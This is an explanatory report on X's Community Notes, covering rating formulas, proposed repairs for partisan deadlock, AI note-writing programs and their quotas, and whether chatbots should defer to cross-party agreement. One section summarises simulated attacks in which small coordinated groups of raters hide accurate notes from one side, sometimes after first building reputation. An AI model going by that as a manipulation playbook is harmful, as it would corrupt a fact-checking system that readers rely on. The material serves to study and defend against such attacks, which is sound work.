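Under "surprisingly popular" scoring, each rater judges whether a note is accurate and predicts what share of the other raters will say it is. The answer that gets more support than predicted wins. The reasoning is that people who know an uncommon fact usually also know that others don't.

Suppose that 55% of raters call Note B accurate. Its supporters predicted 65% on average and its opponents predicted 35%, so the overall prediction was 51.5%. "Accurate" wins because its actual support exceeded the prediction. A misleading note with the same approval could lose, because the predictions add information that the approval rate doesn't contain. But Note B's opponents could defeat it by predicting 70%, which would raise the overall prediction to about 67%, above the actual 55%. Even honest predictions might mostly reflect how stubborn each camp thinks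 the other is.

Peer prediction is a related family of methods that score people by how their answers compare with those of other raters, in order to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth. Goyal and colleagues compare their sensitivity weights to such a score. These methods could help Note B only if some members of the resentful camp privately think better of it than their votes suggest. The methods also assume that raters don't coordinate, but a politically organized camp can easily do so.

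### Rewriting the note

A platform could also keep the formula and rewrite the note. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to combine the undecided notes on a post into 100 candidate versions. A second model predicted how a random sample of real raters would judge each version, based on each rater's past leniency and viewpoint. The researchers ran these predictions through the Community Notes formula and kept the version with the highest score.

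One of their examples is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if he won re-election. An existing note correctly said that he lacked the authority, while another began "He's not going to do it". The combined version kept the point about his authority, left out the dismissive remark, and added that his administration was working to remove medical debt from credit reports. It seems to have become more acceptable without losing the main correction.

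De and colleagues asked recruited participants to compare the new notes with the best existing ones on 100 posts, and the participants preferred the new note 75.2% of the time. In a second experiment, participants rated the new notes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries 61.5% of the time, so choosing versions for their predicted approval did help. But the participants were not contributors, and a preference for one note over another doesn't show that either would reach the threshold. The simulated jury was also imperfect. On past posts, it identified the highest-scoring existing note 70% of the time, about twice as often as chance.

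Note B would appear if a rewrite raised approval in the resentful camp from 0.15 to 0.25 without losing support in the other. This is plausible when people object to the tone or to missing context, but less so when they object to the fact itself. Contributors wrote 51 notes debunking the Los Angeles ballot rumor, presumably in a variety of wordings, and X displayed none of them.

Choosing versions by predicted approval also risks the dilution discussed earlier. De and colleagues rejected versions that were biased, speculative or too long, or that added new links. None of these checks requires a version to keep the most important fact. If the version without the county's disposal record had the highest predicted approval, the system would choose it. A designer could reduce this risk by discarding any version that omits a necessary fact, but someone would first have to list the facts the correction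 needs.

Better evidence may persuade some raters whom softer wording would not. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that identifies what a post and its undecided notes leave unclear, then searches the web for answers. One post claimed that Democrats had voted to make the government publish child sexual abuse material. The program flagged that the post did not name the law and found that it was the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly bars the release of such material.

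In offline comparisons, people preferred the program's notes to displayed human-written notes 69% of the time. The program wrote notes for 99% of the test posts, whereas a simplified version of Supernotes worked on only the 54% that had undecided notes to combine. But every test post already had a displayed note, so the experiment left out posts where raters hadn't agreed on any note.

Contributors to a collaborative note suggest changes, and the note is rewritten repeatedly to win more of them over. Raters who approved the first version may not have approved the fifth. Unless the platform asks them again after a substantial change, it may claim agreement on a text that some of them never accepted.

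### What to do when agreement fails

If no rewrite wins over the resentful camp, the platform could display Note B with a label that discloses the split between raters with different viewpoints and links to the evidence. This would be more honest than implying that both sides had approved the note. But a misleading note with the same ratings would qualify too. The label could also create false balance by making a settled fact look disputed, and Koehler's experiments with paired comments suggest this risk is real.

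Experts could instead decide the cases that raters cannot. They could distinguish Note B from a misleading note with identical ratings. The number of cases makes this difficult. In the data behind *Two Fault Lines*, about 970,000 notes had at least 50 ratings, and X had displayed 18.3% of them. The other roughly 790,000 did not appear, although raters had agreed that some of those were unhelpful.

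Experts would have to concentrate on the most widely viewed posts, but they could settle many notes at once. A single ruling on the county's results would have covered every note about the Los Angeles rumor. The drawback is a loss of legitimacy, since most Republicans already thought fact-checkers were biased. The camps might accept experts more readily if they had helped choose them before any dispute arose. *Two Fault Lines* also recommends fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging, but only for communities with too few raters.

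Provisional display would put a promising note under the post while rating continues. For example, X could show any note that scores at least 0.30 after 20 ratings, and apply the usual threshold a day later. Note B would then be visible on the first day, when a correction does the most good. X currently delays notes for up to three hours after they qualify. But a misleading note could also appear for that day, and many of its readers would never learn that X had removed it. An organized group would need to control only the first 20 ratings to get such a note displayed.

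### Attacks that any repair must survive

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* also simulated attacks on X's published code, in which some raters deliberately marked down notes they recognized as good enough to display. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the system hid every helpful note and displayed only unhelpful ones.

In the attack most relevant to partisan asymmetry, the bad raters marked down helpful notes from only one side of the viewpoint scale. When they made up about 20% of all raters, every helpful note on that side stayed hidden, while notes on the other side were unaffected. In more polarized simulations, or when raters tended to choose notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

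X's filter for poor raters did not prevent this, because once enough people reject good notes, they determine the outcomes the filter relies on. Any weighting based on agreement has the same weakness. The researchers suggest looking for a sudden drop in the display rate of one side's notes, but the software's estimates of which side a note belongs to become less reliable during an attack.

The bad raters in these simulations were scattered at random, but real groups can choose their targets. The median note in *Two Fault Lines* has 37 ratings, so seven or eight people could supply about 20% of them.

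Goyal and colleagues tested their weights against groups of 10 to 80 raters who all marked down good notes from the other side. The attacks still lowered the notes' scores, but the new weights reduced a measure of the damage by 8% to 39%, depending on group size. The researchers also warn that a reputation system gives people a reason to manipulate it. For example, someone could build influence by carefully rating thousands of notes about scams, then use that influence during an election.

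To test how much the results depend on a few very active raters, Nudo and colleagues reran X's scoring without the ratings of the ten most active people, out of about 1.3 million. Of 152,565 displayed notes, 4,587 (3.0%) no longer qualified for display. Removing the 10,000 most active raters, about 0.8% of the total, changed the results much more, and the overlap between the old and new lists of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%. (The paper gives the share of raters removed as roughly 0.007%, which is too small by a factor of 100.)

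The researchers removed ratings rather than adding hostile ones, so this was not an attack. They did not report what happens when the same number of ratings is removed at random, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from who the raters were. The lost notes suggest that very active raters help many corrections appear and also block some.

That complicates one of the study's proposals, a cap on how much each person's ratings can count. A cap would make the system less dependent on a few people, but it could leave more notes without enough ratings. It also might not be politically neutral, since the most active tenth of raters leaned toward defending Republicans' posts. Republicans could therefore see a cap as an attempt to reduce their influence.

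### The repairs compared

The effects on Note B in this table come from the simplified example.

| Repair | Effect on Note B | Status and evidence | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.35 | Appears | Proposal; a looser standard in 2022 helped uncontested notes more | Raters in the approving camp |
| Second viewpoint scale | None by itself; could appear if agreement on either scale is enough | Tested offline; predictions improved by about 6% | Whoever decides which agreement counts |
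| Rating Impact | Unclear; may drive away the raters it needs | Deployed; signs of conformity | Raters who determine most outcomes |
| Weights for sensitivity to quality | Probably stays hidden | Tested offline by Goyal and colleagues | Raters whose earlier judgments define quality |
| Weights for predictability | Score falls to 0.33 | Tested offline by Alimohammadi and colleagues | Consistent raters, including partisans |
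| Tests with known answers | Could appear | Proposal | Whoever decides the answers |
| Note Diligence | Stays hidden | Deployed as a filter | Raters who apply the tags |
| Double weight for approval against one's own side | Appears, unless opponents exploit the reward | Proposal | Raters not to disguise their views |
| Surprisingly popular scoring | Could appear if predictions are honest | Proposal for notes | Raters to predict honestly |
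| Supernotes | Appears if the objection was to wording or missing context | Tested with readers on 100 posts by De and colleagues | The language model and simulated jury |
| Collaborative notes | Same as Supernotes | No test on blocked corrections | Contributors who revise the note |
| Disclosed split | Appears with a label | Proposal | Readers to interpret the disagreement |
| Expert decision | Appears if the experts are right | Proposal for deadlocked notes | The experts and whoever appoints them |
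| Provisional display | Appears for a limited time | Proposal | The earliest raters |
| Cap on each rater's influence | Unknown | Proposal; Nudo and colleagues tested removing raters, not capping them | Whoever sets the cap |

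## What happens when a language model writes to win agreement?

A language model that writes to win agreement can get more notes displayed, partly by avoiding posts that are likely to divide raters. The largest such program on X, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of the displayed ones, but its notes received 22% of the ratings. Many of its notes appear on posts where no person had proposed one. But most of its filters cannot distinguish a correction that one camp would block from one that nobody needs.

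### How an AI program earns the right to write

Anyone can run an AI writer through a public interface. The X account they use must have a verified email address and phone number, and it can't already belong to a contributor. Raters see a label identifying the note as AI-written.

A new program must first pass three automated tests on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must not look abusive. The third test uses a model called ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. X trained ClaimOpinion on raters' tags and the eventual status of past notes, so a program's notes have to resemble successful ones before anyone rates them. According to Miller and colleagues, 65 accounts had started this process, 32 had proposed notes to raters, and 19 were still active.

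### From 682,889 posts to 946 displayed notes

The Community Writer uses the same interface as everyone else's programs, although SpaceXAI, which employs the Community Notes team, built it. It works in four steps:

1. Choosing posts. A model predicts whether each post will get a displayed note. It uses the post's text and engagement, and the author's record, including what happened to earlier notes.
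2. Drafting. Two language models research the post. One is Grok 4.20, and the other is a version of Grok with further training on what raters had found helpful. Either can decline to write. Otherwise each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best.
3. Rejecting drafts. One filter predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. For posts with images or video, a third checks whether the note's sources support what it says about them.
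4. Deleting notes. The program checks the ratings every minute, including how many came from each side of the viewpoint scale and from the middle. It usually waits for five ratings before deleting a note, but it can act after three if failure looks very likely.

X offers posts to AI programs in four feeds, sorted by how strongly users have signaled that a post needs checking. A post can enter the largest feed after a single indirect signal, such as someone asking Grok whether it is true. Over 28 days in June 2026, the Community Writer reduced that feed as follows:

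| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the largest feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the post filter | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Received a proposed note | 8,981 |
| Received a displayed note | 946 |

Most of the posts it dropped probably needed no correction. A program that proposed a note on each of them would overwhelm the raters, and many notes already get too few ratings.

### What the filters learn from a deadlock

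The post filter learns from past posts, which its makers label by whether any writer's note on them was displayed. None of the notes on the Los Angeles ballot rumor were displayed. If the posts about that rumor entered the training data, they would have the same label as jokes and accurate weather reports. The filter could then learn to skip similar rumors, and its makers' test would count those decisions as correct.

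The same test does show another drawback of the filter, which removed about a quarter of the posts in the largest feed on which a person's note had won agreement. The feed contained 73.4% of all posts with displayed notes written by people before filtering, and 55.8% after. Some of the removed posts were probably too obscure for an early prediction of success. But neither percentage includes posts whose accurate notes all deadlocked, because those posts never had a displayed note.

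Deletion adds to the pressure. If a note like Note B, the accurate correction that one camp resents, gets three favorable ratings from one side and two unfavorable ones from the other, a model trained to predict success would probably delete it, even though more people in the resentful camp might read and approve the note if it stayed up. The program can try again after one hour and after three, but it rarely proposes a second version. In June it drafted revisions for 35,993 posts, proposed 1,363 of them and got 78 displayed.

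The program is more lenient when many users want a note. It switches off the post filter for the smallest feed, which contains the most requested posts, and requires less predicted helpfulness as demand rises. A viral election rumor could therefore get through, and AI programs did write some of the notes on the Los Angeles count. The program also has some checks on evidence, since the writing models can decline to write a note when they lack good sources and the screenshot filter checks the sources.

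It is unclear which party gains from this. If notes on false claims popular on the right deadlock most often, the program will leave more of those claims uncorrected. But in the 2023 and 2024 data, notes on Republicans' posts won agreement more often than notes on Democrats' posts. A filter trained on results like these might select Republicans' posts for notes more often, which would widen the gap in corrections.

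Miller and colleagues do not report outcomes by party. They show which writers produced the displayed notes on each of ten topics, but not how many posts and drafts the filters discarded on each topic. They also did not check whether the program's notes were accurate. They have released the code, so outsiders could retrain the post filter and compare how often it skips known false claims about elections with how often it skips known scams.

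### How the quota rewards easier subjects

X also limits how many notes an AI program may propose each day. The limit depends on the program's hit rate, which is its displayed notes minus those rated Not Helpful, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. When X calculates the rate over 14 days, it leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings so that writing on obscure posts doesn't lower a program's rate. Deleted notes and undecided notes with ten or more ratings still count against the program.

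Suppose a program's notes succeed at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in the United States, 39% for notes about scams and 6.9% for notes about the 2024 election. To reach a 20% hit rate, the share of scam notes, s, must satisfy

> 39s + 6.9(1 − s) = 20

which gives s = 0.41. The table applies X's quota formula to four mixes.

| Share of notes about scams | Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Election notes displayed per day |
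|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9% | 28 | 2 |
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 3 |
| 41% | 20% | 500 | 20 |
| 100% | 39% | 500 | 0 |

This is a calculation, not a record of any program's behavior. It leaves out Not Helpful verdicts, which would lower the hit rates, and it uses success rates from before AI programs could write notes. X also limits how quickly a program can increase its output.

A program that devotes 41% of its notes to scams gets ten times as many election notes displayed as one that writes only about elections. More scam notes would not raise its limit any further, so the quota doesn't reward a program for abandoning elections altogether. But anyone who wants to correct election rumors on a large scale first has to write many notes on other topics.

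DiResta's midterm program shows this incentive. It looks for requests about American elections and uses several language models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. It submits a note only after she approves it. The harmless health notes it writes to raise its output do well, but raters reacted badly to notes saying that COVID-19 vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer. Health is therefore an easier subject only if the program avoids the disputed parts.

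Her program also has a problem that better wording can't fix. Many state and local government websites block automated access, so the program often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official has already published. By then, a rumor may have reached most of its audience.

### Do raters on both sides like AI notes?

Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it proposed on 1,597 posts with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. The comparison used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were Helpful.

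| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11 points |
| Near the middle | 89.6% | 76.8% | 13 points |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 6 points |

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, but the advantage among right-leaning raters may be smaller than the table suggests. When the researchers accounted for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI notes' advantage was about 10 points on a 100-point scale among left-leaning raters and those near the middle, but only about 1 point among right-leaning raters.

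An uneven gain like this can still get a note displayed. Suppose a note has approval of 0.70 in one camp and 0.40 in the other, which gives it a score of 0.35 in the simplified formula. If an AI version raises approval to 0.80 and 0.41, the score rises to 0.405 and the note appears, even though approval in the reluctant camp rose by only 0.01. Li and Bakker did not separate posts by which party the posts favored, so their results don't show whether AI notes do better with the people they correct.

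Although the AI notes had better ratings, X displayed them less often than the human ones. Timing explains at least part of this. AI programs could write on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When AI and human notes were written on the same post within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

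R Street found the opposite pattern in a much larger set of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. Among political notes, it displayed 15.8% of those by AI and 5.7% of those by humans. R Street concludes that AI programs can bring more corrections to contested topics.

That may be true, but the comparison doesn't use the same posts for people and AI programs. People can write about any post, while AI programs work from posts that users have flagged and may skip the unpromising ones. In Li and Bakker's sample, where the human notes were on posts that an AI program had also chosen, X displayed 18.0% of the human notes, about twice the human average in R Street's data. The choice of posts could therefore account for much of the AI advantage.

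A higher display rate can even accompany fewer corrections. If people write notes on 1,000 false political posts and 5.7% of the notes appear, readers see 57 corrections. If an AI program writes notes on only the 200 easiest posts and 15.8% appear, readers see about 32. The post counts are invented, but the example shows why a program's success rate should be judged together with the number of posts it skipped.

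Many AI notes remain undecided. R Street classified 7,040 of these 22,499 notes as lacking reviews. It attributes the rest, about 69%, to X's filter for polarized ratings, but that filter may also have stopped notes that the other camp had not yet seen. R Street did not check which of those notes were accurate.

Li and Bakker's AI note writer classified 29.0% of the posts it retrieved as not needing a note, and it was instructed to lean that way when unsure. People later wrote notes on 38.6% of those skipped posts, and 7.8% ended up with a displayed human note. So the program missed some corrections that both sides would have accepted. Politics was among the most common subjects of the skipped posts and the most common subject of the posts that received notes, so its frequency among the skipped posts alone doesn't show that the program avoided it.

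### Does the wording get weaker?

The available evidence suggests that, compared with human notes, AI notes leave out insults and opinions more than facts. On posts with both kinds of note, Li and Bakker found that raters with objections called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for human notes. These raters complained about missing key points about equally often, 38.4% of the time for AI notes and 39.0% for human notes. The AI notes were also longer, averaging 36 words versus 27, and cited more sources.

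Their program also linked more often to outlets that independent reviewers rate highly. This is reassuring because raters from the opposing camp were earlier found to be especially harsh on notes citing such outlets, so a program designed to win agreement might have dropped those links.

But this is an incomplete test for false balance, because raters can't complain about a missing fact they have never heard of. Li and Bakker also instructed their program to write notes that people with different viewpoints would approve, and screened the results with ClaimOpinion, rather than training it on ratings. The Community Writer's specially trained version of Grok has been optimized more strongly for raters' approval, and no published comparison shows whether its notes leave out more facts.

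Several of the people involved had proposed this kind of training in a 2025 paper, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, by Li, De and colleagues, including members of X's team. Under their proposal, people and language models would both write notes, but only people would decide which ones appear, and their ratings would help train the models. The paper warns that polished but misleading notes could pass if helpfulness ratings don't closely match accuracy. It also warns that too many AI notes could overwhelm raters and that people might lose interest in writing their own.

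Better research skills could help a model avoid errors that neither camp would notice, but they could also help it assemble convincing evidence for a false claim.

X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, let raters influence the wording directly. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a source but only 1.2% of those expressing a moral or personal judgment, which suggests that it doesn't simply accept any complaint.

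Helpfulness scores generally rose with revision. Among 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, scores rose by about 0.085 more when a suggestion had disputed a factual claim, and by 0.034 less when one came from a rater far from the center of the viewpoint scale. De and colleagues measured approval, not accuracy, so the higher scores could mean that revisions corrected false claims or that they changed true but unpopular ones.

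X showed the public only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. This is largely because few people rated the collaborative notes, which had a median of five raters. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a note's first version also rated its second, so a later version may score higher because different people rated it, not because opponents changed their minds.

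### Do people still decide?

Defenders of AI writing point out that although programs can now propose notes, human ratings still determine which ones appear. The same scoring rule applies to AI and human notes. Anyone who thinks the Community Writer neglects a subject can write notes by hand or build another program.

In June 2026, AI also proposed the only notes on 42% of posts with a displayed note. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Some contributors may never have seen the post, but either way readers received a correction that might not otherwise have existed. When the Community Writer and another writer both covered a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

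Still, raters can only approve notes that someone proposes, and the program skips posts and rejects drafts based on a prediction of what raters would have said. It can also delete a note after three ratings, based on those ratings and a prediction, although a note normally needs about five ratings even to be marked Not Helpful.

The freedom to build a rival is also less useful if the rival wants to work mainly on elections, because the quota would keep it small. R Street warns that a few high-volume operators could give the whole system a consistent slant, even though each note has to win agreement. They could do this just by choosing which posts to write about. If every note is accurate and acceptable to both camps, but most are about one party's mistakes, raters judging one note at a time would have no reason to object.

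Skipping contested posts does less harm if people still write notes on them. In June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI note, and Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-moving or subtle topics. R Street found no sign that AI was displacing human writers up to March 2026, when people were still writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But AI programs wrote only 12.7% of notes that March. Three months later, the Community Writer alone wrote 41%, and it is too early to know whether people will keep writing the notes it leaves out.

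## Should a model defer to cross-party agreement when it answers?

A platform can leave a disputed note undecided, but a chatbot has to reply as soon as a user asks a question. If the user asks whether officials shredded 9,000 ballots, the model can say yes, say no, hedge or decline, and the user will draw some conclusion from any of these. Cross-party agreement is a reasonable guide for handling questions of value and choosing words, but a poor one for checkable facts, because the user gets a vague reply instead of a correction when the parties disagree.

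Chatbots may already be replacing some Community Notes. In the three months after Grok became available on X, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the trend of the previous three months, according to a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou described by the news site Indicator. That baseline is short, so Grok may not be the only cause.

### Three forms of deference

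Deference means letting cross-party agreement settle what a model asserts, hedges or leaves out. A developer could use agreement in three ways:

- As a training reward: the developer rewards answers that both camps approve of, and the model learns to write more like them.
- As a condition for asserting a claim: the model states something as fact only if both camps accept it, and otherwise hedges.
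- As a guide to wording only: the evidence determines what the answer says, and agreement helps choose among accurate ways of saying it.

If a model asserted only claims that both parties accept, either party could block it from plainly correcting that party's own false claims. In the earlier example, where each camp blocked half of the corrections of its own side, the model would hedge on 150 of Party A's false claims and 50 of Party B's.

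The condition would also stop a model from asserting a falsehood that only one party believes, which is useful because models make mistakes. But a model can hedge when its evidence is weak without first checking which party objects.

A training reward is harder to notice because no explicit rule triggers the hedge. The model learns to hedge and may do so even on questions that nobody rated. Ordinary training on human preferences may be enough to cause this. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after this kind of training. The model often completed political prompts in a partisan voice before the training, and gave balanced, multi-perspective text on every prompt afterward.

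### When a both-sides answer wins

Suppose a developer sets the reward equal to the lower of the two camps' approval, so that a model can't earn a high reward by pleasing one side. A user asks about the shredding truck, and the model considers three answers:

- The blunt answer: "No. The photograph is two years old, and the truck was carrying blank surplus ballots."
- The both-sides answer: "Officials say the ballots were blank, while others have raised concerns about how the county handled them."
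- The sourced answer: the same facts as the blunt answer, with a link to the disposal record and a statement from Party A's own election observer, who watched the workers load the truck.

| Answer | Approval in Party B's camp | Approval in Party A's camp | Reward (lower figure) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Both-sides | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sourced | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.735 |

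The both-sides answer scores well above the blunt one and slightly below the sourced one. This reward can therefore produce false balance if no answer like the sourced one exists, or if the model doesn't find it during training.

This reward is also harsher on contested facts than the basic Community Notes formula, which works more like an average. An average would rank the blunt answer above the both-sides answer. Under the lower-figure rule, the blunt answer would still earn 0.30 even if everyone in Party B's camp approved of it.

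A chatbot can sometimes cite a source that the doubters trust. For the Los Angeles ballot rumor, it could cite the prosecutor from Trump's Justice Department who rejected the claim. Nobody has tested whether that would persuade people who believed the rumor. For many rumors, no such person has investigated.

Training may miss a good answer even when one exists. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards for the group. If one answer in 100 resembles the sourced answer, a group of eight will include one only about 8% of the time. In most of the other groups, the both-sides answer will get the highest reward. Errors in the approval estimates could also hide the sourced answer's lead, which is only 0.02.

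### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray (2025) makes the most developed proposal for using agreement in this way in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. He argues that a model's answer on a controversial topic should aim for "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side, and the same percentage of each side, would say the answer fairly includes their perspective. People can approve of an answer without liking its conclusion, as long as they agree that it represents their view fairly among others.

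*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. The only answers considered are those on the Pareto frontier, where no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer chosen from these is the one with the smallest imbalance, usually measured as |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of the answer.

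In the shredding example, both camps prefer the sourced answer to the both-sides answer, so the definition excludes the both-sides answer. The sourced answer then wins because its gap is 0.23, compared with 0.65 for the blunt answer. But a small change would reverse this. If approval of the both-sides answer were 0.61 in Party B's camp and 0.63 in Party A's, it would stay on the frontier and win with a gap of 0.02. A rule that maximized the lower of the two camps' approval figures would still choose the sourced answer, by 0.62 to 0.61.

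In theory, the two rules give the same result if there are enough possible answers to include one on the frontier that both sides like equally. Stray and colleagues found that the rules also gave similar results on their data.

Those data came from 7,434 Americans, who rated answers to questions on 20 issues such as abortion, gun control and immigration. The researchers adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged, and collected eight answers to each. Five were default answers from different companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side of the issue and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph from each side.

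| Type of answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

These scores are average ratings on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", not percentages of people who approved. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. On average, each side rated it less than 0.10 below an answer arguing for that side, although the gap for conservatives on abortion was 0.26.

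The results show that people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same answer. But the researchers deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether people favored carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate was changing. The results therefore don't show what happens when one side has its facts wrong. The researchers leave factual disputes to future work, but expect that the need to satisfy opponents will encourage accuracy.

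Stray argued in 2025 that if people care about accuracy, a side that notices missing evidence or bad logic will withhold its approval, which would help keep false claims out of answers. But Party A's supporters can withhold approval from a true statement just as easily as Party B's can from a false one. A vague answer that both sides tolerate could avoid both objections.

Adding a question about accuracy to the survey might not help much. Stray and colleagues found that ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion were strongly correlated, and they cite research on news in which perceived accuracy was correlated with the same general judgment. A person who dislikes an answer may call it inaccurate for that reason.

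Participants seldom disliked the balanced answers, but when they did, their comments were more likely to complain of false even-handedness. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." That is a strong political opinion about vouchers, but the same complaint would be correct about the shredding truck, and the approval scores could look identical in both cases.

The proposal also needs a way to decide which views to include in an answer. Stray would include views that many people hold or that seriously affect many people, so a popular false belief can qualify. He thinks a model shouldn't constantly hedge about the shape of the earth but should give the best flat-earth arguments to a user who believes the earth is flat. He hopes the user would then find the case for a round earth more convincing.

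His reason is that people who hold opposing views have equal dignity, even if their views are not equally good. That is a good argument for explaining a mistaken belief respectfully, but it doesn't require the model to leave the dispute open. The earlier experiments on false balance suggest that plainly stating what the evidence supports can prevent much of the damage.

### Rewarding the midpoint

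In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a judge model instead of surveys. They wanted to correct subtle political slant. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam. For each training topic, another model wrote one answer with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. The judge rated the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left-wing answer) to 5 (as right-wing as the right-wing answer).

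An answer at 3, the midpoint, earns the most for balance. The training multiplies this by a second reward for substance, so that the model can't succeed by saying nothing. The paper's reward values give these totals:

| Answer | Substance | Balance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive, at the midpoint | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Substantive, leaning somewhat to one side | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Fence-sitting, at the midpoint | 1 | 4 | 4 |
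| Substantive, as slanted as one of the two examples | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Empty or incoherent | 0 | Any | 0 |

The system scores a substantive balanced answer much higher than a fence-sitting one. But an accurate answer would score 3, less than a fence-sitting one, if the judge mistook it for a strongly partisan answer. The judge's instructions reduce this risk by listing false balance as a form of bias, so a careful judge could place a plain statement of fact at the midpoint.

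The midpoint reward applied to about 500 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A model selected those with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics, such as abortion, gun control, climate policy and political figures, and dropped pure science and history topics unrelated to policy. This would exclude a question about how dinosaurs died out but include "Tell me about climate policy", and a good answer to that includes facts about warming.

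If the left and right examples contain the same facts with different slants, an answer midway between them can keep those facts. But if they differ on the facts, there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is true. If officials destroyed 9,000 ballots according to one example and none according to the other, that is no reason to conclude that they destroyed 4,500. Phan and colleagues intend their method to leave consensus positions unchanged, and they acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

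After training, a small open model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on even treatment of paired topics and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. Neither score measures accuracy. The test also pairs public figures, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with Marjorie Taylor Greene, and rewards similar framing of both. It would be unfair for a model to criticize one and refuse to criticize the other, but describing their records in equally favorable terms would be false balance if one had made many more false claims.

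Phan and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, and they take this as a reason to correct the lean afterward. The correction makes sense if the lean comes from an unrepresentative choice of training facts. But if part of the lean comes from one side making factual errors more often, removing that part would make the model less accurate.

### Rules from developers and governments

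Developers' rules differ slightly on what a model should do when the facts are settled but the parties still disagree. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarizes the company's published rules, under which its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and default to objectivity. Read literally, these rules mean a model should give the disposal record more weight than Party A's disbelief.

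Stray objects that objectivity is too incoherent to be the main standard, since a writer can deceive people using only true facts. An objective model can report that the ballots were blank, but objectivity doesn't determine whether the answer should mention the county's previous mistakes. People in both parties could reasonably help decide that.

Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which Phan and colleagues reproduce with small changes in wording, cover empirical positions as well as political ones. When a user asks for the case for a position, Claude should present the best version of it and then add "opposing perspectives or empirical disputes". This rule works well if someone asks for the case that officials shredded real ballots, because Claude would have to mention the evidence against that claim.

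If someone asks for the case that the ballots were blank, the same rule requires an opposing view that lacks good evidence. Claude could avoid false balance by describing the rumor and explaining why the record refutes it. The instructions call for "a fair and accurate overview" of political topics where debate is ongoing, but politicians can keep debating a question long after the evidence has settled it.

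When Phan and colleagues tested these instructions, Claude's score for even treatment rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

Stray and colleagues report that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors' AI to be "ideologically neutral". It is unclear from that phrase alone whether a model would still count as neutral when it states a fact that one party rejects.

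Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. Critics said this risked giving fringe views equal time, and many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy altogether. A chatbot under similar pressure could present false balance or refuse to answer.

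### What Grok and Perplexity tell users

Chatbots in public use do not seem to rate the two parties as equally accurate. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analyzed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to request fact-checks of posts by Republicans.

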